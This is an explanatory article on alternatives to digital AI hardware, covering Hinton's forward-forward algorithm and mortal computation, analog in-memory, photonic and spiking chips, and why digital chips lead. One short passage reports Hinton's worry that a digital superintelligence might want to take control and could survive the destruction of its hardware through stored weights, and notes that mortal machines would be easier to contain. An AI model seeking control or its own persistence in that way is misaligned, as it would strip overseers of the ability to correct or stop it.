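# Will analog, neuromorphic or "mortal computation" hardware become an important path for AI?

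## What is mortal computation, and why did it make Hinton more worried about digital AI?

Mortal computation is a proposed way of building AI in which what a machine learns works only on the physical device that learned it. When the device breaks, the knowledge is lost. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed it in 2022 as a way to run AI on very little power. It belongs to a family of alternatives to the ordinary digital chip, which includes analog circuits, chips that compute with light, chips modelled on the brain, devices that exploit random physical fluctuations, and living neurons in a dish. Nearly all AI still runs on digital chips. By May 2023 Hinton had come to think that digital machines have a large advantage over the low-power alternative, which was part of the reason they alarmed him.

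A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after setting negative totals to zero. The weights hold what the network has learned. Training adjusts them over many examples, and they then stay fixed when the model is used on new inputs. The standard training method, backpropagation, compares the network's output with the right answer and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error.

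A digital chip stores each weight as a string of ones and zeros, and runs its transistors at high enough power to keep the two distinct. Because of this exactness, the same file of weights gives the same results on a million chips. The exactness also takes energy, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes on the order of 64 single-bit operations. An analog circuit represents a number as a physical quantity, such as a voltage, and multiplies through the physics of the circuit. It can use far less power, but no two analog devices are exactly alike, so weights that suit one device work less well on another.

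### The forward-forward algorithm

Backpropagation is poorly suited to such hardware. It needs the exact slope of every step in the forward calculation, meaning how much the step's output would change if its input changed slightly, and nobody knows those slopes for a circuit with many small manufacturing quirks. The review *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) adds that backpropagation usually needs dedicated extra circuitry in analog form, and that mismatches between devices introduce errors into the result. Engineers could instead change the weights slightly at random and keep the changes that help, but with billions of weights changing at once, the effect of any one of them is too small to detect amid the noise.

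Hinton, in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, proposed a way round this that replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network receives two sorts of data. Positive data are real: an image of a handwritten 7, say, with a code for the label "7" in its first ten pixels. Negative data are fakes, such as the same image with the wrong label. Each layer has a goal of its own, which is to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fakes. Hinton measures the strength of the response by the layer's "goodness", the sum of the squares of its units' activities y, and converts it into a probability that the input is real:

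p(real) = σ(Σ y² − θ)

Here θ is a threshold and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For example, if a layer has two units with activities 3 and 4, its goodness is 9 + 16 = 25. With a threshold of 23, the difference is 2, and σ(2) gives a probability of about 0.88 that the input is real. Training adjusts the layer's weights to raise the goodness of real inputs and lower the goodness of fake ones. The change to each weight depends on the input arriving at that weight, the activity of the unit it feeds, and the error in the layer's own probability, with no signal coming back from later layers.

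Before passing its activities to the second layer, the first layer divides them by the length of the vector they form, so that 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8. Their squares then always sum to 1, and the second layer receives only their relative sizes. Otherwise, the second layer would have nothing to learn, because it could distinguish real from fake data by the size of its inputs alone.

With this learning rule, an unknown component between two layers does little harm, even if it distorts the signal in an unmeasured and partly random way, because the next layer learns from whatever signal arrives. Backpropagation would have to send an error signal back through the component, which requires a model of what the component does. However, Hinton's version of the rule does assume a known response inside each layer, and he tested it in digital simulation, not on an analog device.

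The tests were small. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a forward-forward network with four hidden layers of 2,000 units misclassified 1.36% of the test images after 60 passes through the training data. Backpropagation reaches about the same error in about 20 passes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, forward-forward networks misclassified 41 to 46% of the test images, while comparable networks trained with backpropagation misclassified 37 to 39%. The gap was much larger on the training images, where forward-forward had errors of 20 to 33% and backpropagation 2% or less. Hinton noted that adding a third hidden layer did not widen the gap in test performance. He left larger networks for later work and expected the biggest models to keep using backpropagation wherever power was not a concern.

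### How well it has scaled

Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, built one of the strongest versions of forward-forward so far and compared it with a backpropagation network that had the same layers and training recipe. Forward-forward reached 91.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and backpropagation 93.73%, a gap of 2.40 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 5.93 points. On ImageNet-100, which has a hundred classes of larger photographs, Chen's version reached only 49.4%, while a different, deeper network that learned its features by backpropagation without labels had reached 75.6%.

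The ImageNet-100 result seems to reflect a limit of Chen's own version of layer-by-layer training, rather than a ceiling on what such training can do with real images, as Chen concludes. In the same comparison, a rival method from 2026 scored 73.01% on ImageNet-100, and another reached 51.58% on the full thousand-class ImageNet. Chen gives no matched backpropagation run for either, so the gap at that size is still unclear. Chen's measurements also weaken the memory argument for forward-forward, which is that it need not store every layer's activities for a backward pass. On an 8 GB graphics card, forward-forward used 7.90 GB and handled 138 images a second, while backpropagation with each batch split in two used 4.18 GB and handled 157.

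The accuracy of forward-forward depends a good deal on which methods the term includes. Each layer in Chen's image networks is trained to identify the right class, whereas Hinton's layers are trained only to distinguish real data from fake. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) tested both kinds on CIFAR-10 with networks of 18 to 56 layers. Backpropagation scored 95 to 96%. Methods that give every layer the class labels scored roughly 5 to 8 points lower, and methods based on goodness alone reached only 31 to 42%.

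Language was harder still. Wu and colleagues trained small language models on web text and scored them by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is left choosing between, so lower is better. With 7 million weights, forward-forward scored 516 and backpropagation scored 138. With 124 million, the scores were 258 and 28. The ratio between them grew from 3.7 to 9.2, contrary to Hinton's early hope that the gap would hold steady. Forward-forward had also stopped improving, since a model less than half the size had already scored 256.

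Wu and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that all the layers learn at once, so the input to each keeps shifting as the layers below it change, and training error falls quickly at first and then stops falling. They also argue that the layers' responses to different inputs become more alike with depth, until the later layers receive nearly the same signal for every input. Backpropagation counteracts this by sending each layer a separate correction for each example. The proofs rely on strong assumptions, such as weights that are random and independent from layer to layer, so their experiment with a 12-layer network is more persuasive. They divided the network into blocks and let error signals flow within a block but not between blocks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.0% with twelve one-layer blocks, 78.7% with a single twelve-layer block, and 85.7% with ordinary backpropagation. By these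 figures, blocking error signals between layers lowers accuracy by about 26 points, and the goodness objective lowers it by about 7 more.

Other local learning rules exist. *Beyond Backpropagation* (Spyra, 2025) found that forward-forward was inefficient on ordinary graphics chips, but that a related rule, Mono-Forward, beat backpropagation on small, fully connected networks and used up to 41% less energy. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* describes a method native to analog circuits. The circuit settles into equilibrium twice, and each weight changes by the difference in squared voltage across its device between the two states, a calculation that still works when the devices are imperfect.

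None of these has trained anything near the size of a modern language model. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of the field, found that all the largest demonstrations used backpropagation or a close relative. It also points out that today's chips suit the big, dense batches of arithmetic that backpropagation uses. Local rules have therefore been tested on hardware better suited to backpropagation, which is a reason not to treat their record so far as final.

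### The proposal, and the change of mind

Computer science has always kept software separate from hardware, so that the same program runs on any machine of the right type. Hinton suggested dropping that principle for machines that learn, which is why he wanted a learning rule of this kind. If a device can learn to use its own quirks, nobody needs to run its circuits at high power to suppress them or manufacture it so precisely. That would cut energy use and fabrication costs, and a network with a trillion weights might run on a few watts.

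In return, the weights become useless on any other device. This prevents theft by copying a file, which matters to regulators, but it also rules out backups and installing the weights on a second machine. Knowledge has to be passed on through distillation, in which a new device trains to imitate the old one's outputs, including the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. Those probabilities teach more than the correct answer alone. For example, a network that gives a picture of a 7 some chance of being a 1, and almost none of being an 8, shows that this 7 looks more like a 1 than an 8, which the label "7" leaves out. The transfer is still approximate, and the new device has to do its own learning.

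In May 2023 Hinton gave a lecture in Cambridge called "Two Paths to Intelligence". In the abstract, published in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he first makes the case for mortal computation but ends by favouring digital computation. He wrote that education is slow and painful, whereas digital copies of one model can each study different data and then average their weight changes, so every copy benefits from what all of them saw. Digital models can also use backpropagation, which scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. Hinton concluded that large digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

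This was a reversal for Hinton, who had spent decades studying the brain as a guide to AI. In a 2026 interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he said he "had always believed that making these digital AIs work more like the brain" would make them smarter, and described suddenly realising that they had something much better. The University of Toronto, reporting on a lecture he gave there in October 2023, attributed his alarm to both the rapid progress of chatbots and digital AI's ability to copy and share.

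Hinton often estimates how much more information digital copies can exchange than people can. Notes on one lecture, published as *Hinton*, give about 100 bits for a human sentence and trillions of bits for each exchange between digital copies. In a June 2026 conversation with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he put the figure at around a trillion bits for a model with a trillion connections. At 100 bits per sentence, a trillion bits is ten billion sentences, which would take a teacher almost 1,600 years to say at one sentence every five seconds, day and night.

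The ratio overstates the machines' advantage because it compares the sizes of two messages, not how much can be learned from them. A weight update cannot carry more information about the world than the copy took in while producing it. A copy that has read a million sentences, at 100 bits each, has taken in at most a hundred million bits, however many weights it then changes. Sharing updates lets copies learn in parallel. If a thousand copies each read something different, each benefits from what all thousand read, so the gain is closer to a thousandfold than to ten billion. That is still enough for the argument, and it agrees with a more modest claim in Hinton's abstract for the University of Toronto's October *Visionary Thinkers* lecture, that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

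A more serious doubt is whether the copies have anything new to share. In 2023 language models learned mostly from text that people had already written, so their knowledge had come through language, the same narrow channel that Hinton was contrasting with sharing between copies. Extra copies trained on the same text would gain little. This doubt has weakened because developers now also train models on the results of the models' own attempts at mathematics and programming, where every copy can try something different. Hinton went further in a PBS interview of November 2026, published in Chinese translation as 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). He said that AI systems have begun to make themselves smarter, and that superintelligence could arrive within a few years, where he had once expected it to take 10 or 20. People still learn more from each example, which Hinton's comparison leaves out.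 A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs.

Pooled learning is a reason to expect very capable machines, but whether they are dangerous also depends on what they want. In the October 2023 abstract, Hinton worried that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people would probably be unable to stop it, so the urgent research question is how to ensure that it never wants to. Copying adds to this worry because a digital mind can survive the total destruction of its hardware as long as its connection strengths are stored somewhere, as Hinton observed in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. A mortal machine would be lost with its hardware and would have to learn most things for itself, which makes it unattractive to AI developers but would also make it easier to contain.

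Hinton still prefers analog computation only for its lower energy use. According to an attendee's notes on *Frontiers of AI*, a 2025 talk in Toronto, the conclusion was that digital computation is preferable if the energy is available.

### Tying computation to a body

Some researchers see the bond between knowledge and hardware as an advantage in itself. In *Mortal Computation* (2023), computer scientist Alexander Ororbia and neuroscientist Karl Friston argue that animal intelligence grows out of the need to stay alive, and that a machine with general intelligence may need something similar at stake. Ororbia works on brain-inspired learning rules, and Friston is known for the free energy principle, which treats anything that persists as if it were constantly reducing the mismatch between its model of the world and what it senses.

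Ororbia and Friston define a mortal computer much more strictly than Hinton does. It must have a boundary with the outside world, across which it senses and acts, and an internal model of that world. It must also have states it needs to maintain, as a body must avoid overheating, and a kind of metabolism for maintaining them. Its inference, its learning and the shaping of its own structure must all follow from the free energy principle, and its designers must develop software and hardware together. An analog chip that learned to recognise digits would be mortal in Hinton's sense but not in theirs, because nothing in it works to keep it running. Ororbia and Friston also distinguish between machines that only regulate themselves, machines that adjust their own targets in advance, and machines that repair and reproduce themselves. The last kind is their candidate for general intelligence.

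Ororbia and Friston have not built one, and they concede that doing so would be far from easy. Their existing examples include the homeostat, an electromechanical device by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby that adjusted its own settings to keep a variable in range, and xenobots, small self-healing clusters of frog cells. These show self-regulation and self-repair, but nothing like general intelligence. The energy argument is also weaker than it appears. Ororbia and Friston note that moving data between memory and processor can take nearly 100 times the power of the arithmetic, and they propose computing inside the memory. The potential energy savings are a good reason to redesign chips, but computing inside the memory does not require weights that nobody can copy.

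Computers made of living neurons are literally mortal. Brett Kagan of the Australian company Cortical Labs and colleagues, including Friston, published the best-known experiment, DishBrain, in 2022. They grew human and mouse neurons in a flat layer over an array of electrodes and connected the array to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Some electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable pulse after a hit and random stimulation after a miss, on the theory that they would reorganise to avoid unpredictable input. Rallies grew longer within minutes. Ororbia and Friston cite the result as simple reinforcement learning and hold that such cultures already meet all five parts of their definition. But a few lines of ordinary code can also play Pong, and a culture's skill is lost when its cells die.

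The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience". In the paper, the word meant responsiveness to sensory input through adaptive internal processes, which is a much weaker claim than the capacity to feel. A group of other neuroscientists objected in the same journal that the word misled readers. Work continued, and in 2023 Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and colleagues set out a research programme called organoid intelligence, which would compute with three-dimensional clusters of human brain cells and include ethical review from the start. In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a self-contained unit that keeps human neurons alive on a chip, so that laboratories without cell-culture expertise could try such experiments.

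The ethical problem becomes more serious as the research succeeds. Ororbia and Friston accept that, on some views, a machine meeting their definition would have moral status. Researchers have no agreed test for whether a cluster of neurons can suffer, and the people who donated the original cells may not have expected them to be used this way.

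## What have analog, photonic and spiking chips achieved so far?

The alternative chips that companies have built are much less radical than a mortal computer. Nearly all of them run networks trained on digital chips, with the aim of using less energy. Analog, photonic and spiking chips all have published measurements, but none has run a model near the size of a leading chatbot. The biggest advertised energy savings come from simulations or from comparisons skewed in the new chip's favor.

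### Analog in-memory computing

Most of the computation in running a neural network is multiplying a list of inputs by a grid of weights. An analog in-memory chip builds this grid physically as a crossbar, in which horizontal input wires cross vertical output wires and a small memory device connects them at each crossing. The device's conductance, or how easily it lets current through, represents the weight. The chip applies each input as a voltage, so the current through each device equals voltage times conductance, and the currents flowing into a vertical wire add up. For example, inputs of 0.2 and 0.3 volts across conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens produce 2 + 6 = 8 microamps, which represents the weighted sum of the inputs.

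The weights never leave the array, which matters more than the efficiency of the multiplication. According to IBM's *Analog In-Memory Computing for Large Language Model Inference*, the main bottleneck for language models used to be arithmetic and is now memory capacity and data movement.

However, the devices are imprecise. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers set a weight by repeatedly adjusting and reading the device's conductance to bring it close to a target, but some error always remains. In phase-change memory, which stores a weight in the partly crystalline structure of a tiny piece of material, the conductance also drifts downwards over time and shifts with temperature. Better circuits can only partly compensate, because the power and area they need grow exponentially with precision.

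Conversion is the other big use of energy. The rest of the machine is digital, so each row needs a converter that turns a number into a voltage, and each column needs one that turns the current back into a number. An array with N rows and N columns does N² multiplications at once but needs only N output conversions, so the output conversion energy per multiplication falls as 1/N. If one conversion takes 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 16×16 array uses 0.125 picojoules on it per multiplication, and a 256×256 array uses about 0.008. Array size is limited, though, because voltage drops along longer wires and a column that sums more devices needs a more precise converter.

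An analog array reduces only the energy a system uses for multiplication. Suppose multiplication takes 60% of the energy and the array does it ten times more efficiently. Out of every 100 units, the 60 for multiplication fall to 6 and the other 40 don't change, so the system uses 46 units, about 2.2 times less than before. Even if multiplication used no energy, the improvement would be only 2.5 times.

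IBM has built the best-documented research chips. One, published in *Nature* in 2023, held 35 million phase-change devices and sustained up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. Five of these chips together held a speech-recognition network of 45 million weights and came close to the accuracy of the digital version. Another IBM chip from 2023 has 64 cores, each with a 256×256 crossbar. It classified 92.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and reached 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt on matrix multiplication. By Nvidia's specifications, the H100, a graphics processor (GPU) from 2022, performs about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. This suggests that the analog chips have three to four times the energy efficiency, but the comparison is rough because the H100's power budget includes a large external memory that the IBM chips lack, while IBM used an older manufacturing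 process.

Language models are much bigger, and noise hurts them more. Büchel and colleagues simulated running Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with more than 3 billion weights, with the noise measured on the 64-core chip. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 79.9% to 58.5%, and its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 82% to 73%. They then retrained the model by distillation from the original, adding random noise to the weights and clipping the largest ones during training. This raised the GSM8K score to 71.4% and the refusal rate to about 81%. The retraining took about 230 hours on 96 GPUs.

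In the same paper, Büchel and colleagues also rounded the retrained model's weights to 4 bits, for use on ordinary digital chips. This version averaged 66.6% across nine benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for the retrained model with analog noise. A standard rounding method applied to the original model, without retraining, reached 67.6%. Analog hardware therefore offers about the same accuracy as 4-bit digital hardware, so the case for it depends on energy savings. The paper cites a possible thousandfold gain in energy efficiency over GPUs, but that figure is for stacked three-dimensional memory arrays much larger than anything in the experiments.

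Researchers in 2026 have mostly tried to make models easier to adapt to noisy hardware. Li, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, kept the analog weights fixed and trained small add-on modules to avoid retraining the whole model for each task. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, applied a similar approach to models with up to 8 billion weights. Earlier studies had stopped at 1 to 3 billion, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026).

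Diffusion language models may suit analog hardware better than ordinary language models. An ordinary model writes one word at a time and cannot revise earlier words, so one mistake caused by noise can lead to others. A diffusion model starts with a masked passage and refines it over several rounds. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in their weights as ordinary ones. They ran part of that test on a cluster of 16 analog flash-memory chips, and few other language-model results in this area come from tests on real hardware.

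These chips are not mortal in Hinton's full sense. Engineers train the weights to work despite the differences between chips of the same type, and can program a replacement from the same digital file. Büchel and colleagues consider analog in-memory hardware rather unsuitable for training.

### The analog companies

Rain AI, a Californian startup backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, came closer than any other company to Hinton's idea. Moore's *Startup and Academics Find Path to Powerful Analog AI* described Rain's early plan to train networks inside the analog circuit with equilibrium propagation, a learning rule that suits analog circuits and works by letting them settle twice. The method had then worked only in simulation, and Rain expected to demonstrate it in hardware in late 2021. Rain later switched to digital in-memory computing, and by mid-2025 it was looking for a buyer after a funding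 round collapsed, according to press reports.

Mythic, which stores weights in analog flash memory, ran out of money in 2022 and recovered with a small rescue round. It raised $125 million in December 2025 on its own claim of 100 times the energy efficiency of GPUs. *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, November 2026) reports on a combination of Mythic's analog technology with digital computing from Videantis, a German processor company.

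EnCharge AI, a spin-out from Princeton University, largely avoids the device problem by keeping weights as ordinary digital bits and doing only the adding in analog form, with charge on capacitors. Capacitors vary little because their values depend mainly on their shape. In 2025 the company announced a laptop chip for which it claims a peak of more than 200 trillion operations per second at about 8 watts, or roughly 24 trillion per watt.

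The most expensive bet is Unconventional AI, founded by Naveen Rao, who previously sold AI companies to Intel and Databricks. In December 2025, it raised $475 million in seed funding at a $4.5 billion valuation. Its design uses coupled oscillators, circuits whose signals repeat in cycles and synchronize with one another. Its first model, Un-0, generates images by starting the oscillators at random points in their cycles, letting them settle, and decoding the result.

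In June 2026, The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* reported that Un-0 matched established image generators such as Stable Diffusion, and that Rao expected a thousandfold cut in power. However, Un-0 runs in a software simulation on digital hardware, because the company had not built a chip. The model's download page, Unconventional's *Un-0*, lists versions that produce images of 32×32 and 64×64 pixels, while the original Stable Diffusion produced 512×512. *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (2026), a separate analysis of related hardware, projects savings of only about tenfold.

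Investors have meanwhile put more money into specialised chips that customers can already use. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Etched, Unconventional AI and Legora Disclose $2.075 Billion in Funding* reported $1 billion in funding for Etched, which makes hardware for running trained models, alongside Unconventional's round. Etched had delivered its first rack in July and held customer contracts worth more than $1 billion.

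### Photonic computing

Photonic chips multiply numbers by making light waves interfere. An interferometer splits a beam of light in two, delays one half slightly, and recombines them. The waves reinforce each other where they line up and cancel where they are out of step. If the delay shifts one wave by an angle φ, a fraction cos²(φ/2) of the light leaves through one exit and the rest leaves through the other. A shift of 60 degrees sends 75% through the first exit, so an input of brightness 0.8 comes out as 0.6, which is 0.8 times 0.75. A mesh of interferometers mixes many beams at once. Two such meshes, with a row of adjustable dimmers or amplifiers between them, can multiply by any matrix, and the answer is ready as soon as the light has crossed the chip.

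Light is poorly suited to the other steps in a neural network. A network needs a nonlinear step between layers, such as setting negative totals to zero. This is hard to do with light because beams at ordinary power pass through each other, so one cannot easily switch another. Light is also hard to store. Photonic processors therefore convert the signal to electronic form after each multiplication, apply the nonlinear step, fetch the next weights from electronic memory and convert back to light. They have the same conversion problem as crossbars, and their optical parts are thousands of times larger than transistors.

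Lightmatter, a California company, was one of two companies that described working photonic processors in *Nature* in April 2025. Its processor combines six chips in one module, with about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. It ran ResNet (an image classifier), the language model BERT and Atari-playing networks at close to ordinary digital accuracy. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt. Nvidia's H100, a GPU that had been on sale for more than two years, is more energy-efficient, at about 1.4 trillion by its 16-bit specifications, although the two processors use different number formats.

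Lightelligence, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and does most of its business in China, designed its processor to minimise delay. The processor combined more than 16,000 photonic components, multiplied by 64×64 matrices, and took as little as 3 nanoseconds per cycle. The company demonstrated it on Ising problems, a family of optimisation puzzles in which short delays matter because each step must wait for the previous one. AI models need much larger matrices, and the time spent fetching their weights would far exceed those few nanoseconds.

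Both companies now put most of their commercial effort into optical links between chips, which is how photonics is reaching AI data centres. Light suits this job because it carries a lot of data over a distance with little loss, and a link does not have to do precise analog arithmetic or store anything. Large AI systems also spend much of their time and energy passing data between digital processors. Lightmatter raised $400 million at a $4.4 billion valuation in October 2024, largely to sell its Passage interconnect. Bigger companies have since entered the market. Nvidia announced network switches with built-in optics in March 2025, and in December 2025 Marvell agreed to buy Celestial AI, a rival in optical links, for $3.25 billion.

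### Spiking chips

A spiking neural network saves energy because it is idle most of the time. Each unit adds up incoming pulses, called spikes, until the total crosses a threshold, then sends its own spike and resets. In *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, Oliver Rhodes of the University of Manchester told Scallan (2026) that his group's systems put processors to sleep when no spikes arrive. The systems also keep memory beside the processors that use it, which reduces data movement, as a crossbar does.

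Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip from 2021, has 120 such cores. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of the chips into Hala Point, a machine at Sandia National Laboratories with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. Intel reported more than 15 trillion operations per second per watt, but it measured this on a synthetic network with 90% of its connections removed, about 10% of its units active, and random noise as input. SpiNNaker2, developed at the Technical University of Dresden as a successor to Manchester's million-processor SpiNNaker, has 152 small conventional processors on each chip. The company SpiNNcloud has sold SpiNNaker2 machines to Sandia and to Leipzig University. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 are both fully digital, so neither is an example of mortal computation.

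In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Abreu, Zhu and colleagues report the most ambitious language-model test so far. They used a 370-million-weight model that replaces matrix multiplication with additions by restricting nearly all weights to −1, 0 or 1 times a common scale. They ran one block of the model on a Loihi 2 chip and estimated from preliminary tests that the whole model would run at 41.5 tokens (word fragments) per second, using 405 millijoules per token. A 500-million-weight Qwen model on an Nvidia Jetson, a small GPU for robots and cameras, ran at about 15 tokens per second and used at least 785 millijoules per token.

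That is a twofold energy saving, but the Loihi model averaged about 40% on six language tests, compared with 51% for Qwen. Abreu and colleagues also report an energy advantage of at least 14 times over an H100, but the H100 was serving a single user. It drew only about 135 of its 700 watts while running the same model, so most of the chip was idle. When the H100 could process a prompt of 16,000 tokens in parallel, it used 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 for Loihi 2. Data centres keep GPUs busy by serving many users together, so the single-user figure applies mainly to devices that people carry or install on their own.

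### The dispute over energy

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the networks used in image recognition, has criticised spiking hardware since at least 2014, when IBM announced a spiking chip called TrueNorth. His main complaint was that nobody had shown spiking networks matching conventional ones on difficult tasks, so it made little sense to design chips around them. That gap has nearly closed on image recognition. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared a spiking network with a conventional equivalent on ImageNet, and both scored 78.2 to 78.3%. The debate has therefore moved to energy use, which was supposed to be the strongest argument for spiking.

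A conventional network performs one multiply-add per connection. A spiking network usually represents a unit's output by how often it fires over T time steps, and each spike triggers one addition per connection. If units fire in a fraction r of the steps, each connection requires T×r additions on average. Spiking saves energy only if T×r is smaller than the energy of a multiply-add divided by that of an addition. *STEP* (2025), a benchmarking study, uses figures of 4.6 picojoules for a multiply-add and 0.9 for an addition, a ratio of about 5.1. With 4 time steps and a 10% firing rate, T×r is 0.4, and the arithmetic takes about a thirteenth as much energy as in a conventional network. With 32 steps and a 20% rate, which Yan and colleagues associate with high-accuracy spiking models, T×r is 6.4, and the spiking network uses more energy.

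This calculation is still too favorable to spiking networks. Conventional networks can use low-energy, low-precision multiplication and can skip inputs that are zero. If 80% of inputs are zero, the limit on T×r falls from 5.1 to about 1. Spiking networks may also have to fetch a weight from memory again for every spike. Yan and colleagues included all of this in a model of typical neuromorphic hardware, pairing each spiking network with a conventional one of equal capacity. At 5 time steps, the spiking network used less energy only if its units fired less than 5.7% of the time.

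Real networks tend to miss that target. When Yan and colleagues ran a spiking image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 5 time steps, its units fired 7.1% of the time and it used 1.4 times as much energy as an equivalent conventional network. With 3 steps, the two networks used the same energy, but the spiking network's accuracy fell from about 92% to 82%. These energy figures are calculated from measured firing rates, and a real chip could do better or worse. The calculations also assume that the spiking network can reuse each weight across all its time steps, which favors the spiking network.

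Other studies also found that the energy used by memory can outweigh savings in arithmetic. In *STEP*, a spiking transformer used slightly less energy for arithmetic than a low-precision conventional one, but more overall once memory was included. In *All in one timestep* (2025), memory access used about a thousand times as much energy as the arithmetic. The paper made spiking networks two to three times more efficient by sending spikes of several sizes in a single time step. But a single spike with several possible sizes is close to an ordinary low-precision number, so the improvement came partly from making the network less like a brain.

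Defenders answer that static photographs are the wrong test. A photograph doesn't change over time, so a spiking network has to spread it artificially over several steps. A sensor's signal already arrives over time, and most of the time it barely changes. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, gives the example of event cameras, whose pixels report only when the light falling on them changes. These cameras work in glare and near-darkness, and track fast motion without blur. When little in the scene is changing, the firing rate is close to zero, well under any of the limits above. The chip can also respond without waiting for the next full frame.

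Companies sell spiking chips in this market. Riaz notes that the Australian company BrainChip ships a processor for low-power cameras and sensors, and expects such chips to work alongside GPUs rather than replace them. The Dutch company Innatera, featured in Electronic Design's *Is Neuromorphic Computing the Way for AI?* (2026), makes spiking microcontrollers for similar uses. The defenders' argument is convincing for a doorbell or a hearing aid, but weak for a data centre running language models, where the chips are always busy and processing each token uses billions of weights.

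Headline comparisons with GPUs rarely mention such limits. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, July 2026) reported on a chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described in *Science*. The chip computes inside its memory and reconstructs the folded surface of a patient's brain in under half a second, fast enough to guide a surgeon during an operation. The team said it was 50 to 478 times faster than systems using Nvidia's A100, so the headline gave only the top of the range. These figures measure speed on one specialised task, not energy use, and the A100 dates from 2020. The result doesn't show how fast the chip would run a language model, or whether it could run one at all.

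## Why do digital chips keep their lead, and how long can they go on improving?

Digital chips lead in AI partly because they were already cheap and plentiful when neural networks became practical. Hooker (2020) named this kind of luck in *The Hardware Lottery*. By Hooker's definition, a research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

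Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had the main ingredients by 1989, including backpropagation, but the processors of the time ran instructions largely one after another and were slow to fetch data from memory. Engineers built special chips for neural networks, including an analog one in 1991, but these had too few customers to fund new versions. The breakthrough came in the 2000s with GPUs, which were developed for video games and do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers did the same job with two such cores and four GPUs.

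Builders of alternative hardware like the hardware lottery argument. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip startup Extropic, argues that language models took their present form because GPUs were available, and that different hardware might have led to more efficient AI. That is possible, but the lottery explains why digital chips lead, not whether anything else would have been better. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on other hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that the lottery can also speed up research by concentrating effort on what existing machines do well. Bad luck is also a weaker explanation for some rivals, such as spiking networks, which have had their own chips for more than a decade and whose energy savings still depend on signals that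 rarely change.

### The cost of switching

Software is the best-known barrier. Nvidia's CUDA, released in 2007, lets programmers use the company's GPUs for general calculation. Developers usually write a model in PyTorch, a higher-level toolkit, which calls on CUDA routines that engineers have spent years tuning. Compilers translate the model into instructions for the chip, dividing each calculation among thousands of processing units. The maker of a new chip must supply its own version of all this, and one missing operation can stop a model from running. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), people responded to the company's first hardware by asking how to program it. Extropic has since built software layers modelled on PyTorch and CUDA. In a16z's *Investing in Unconventional*, even an investor in Unconventional AI wrote that a newcomer needs a large jump in performance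 to win a place in the market alongside Nvidia.

CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, protects Nvidia more than it protects digital computing. Google's TPUs are also digital AI chips but use a different compiler, and they already train some of the largest models. AI coding agents should also make it cheaper to write software for a new chip, since much of the work is adapting known routines that a computer can test automatically.

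Dense matrix multiplication ties AI more strongly to digital chips, because GPUs and TPUs are both built around it. During training, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses large matrix multiplications to process a whole passage at once. Other designs run less well on these chips. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs, as Hooker recounts. Analog crossbars and photonic meshes also multiply matrices, so AI's reliance on this operation puts them at less of a disadvantage than spiking or probabilistic chips.

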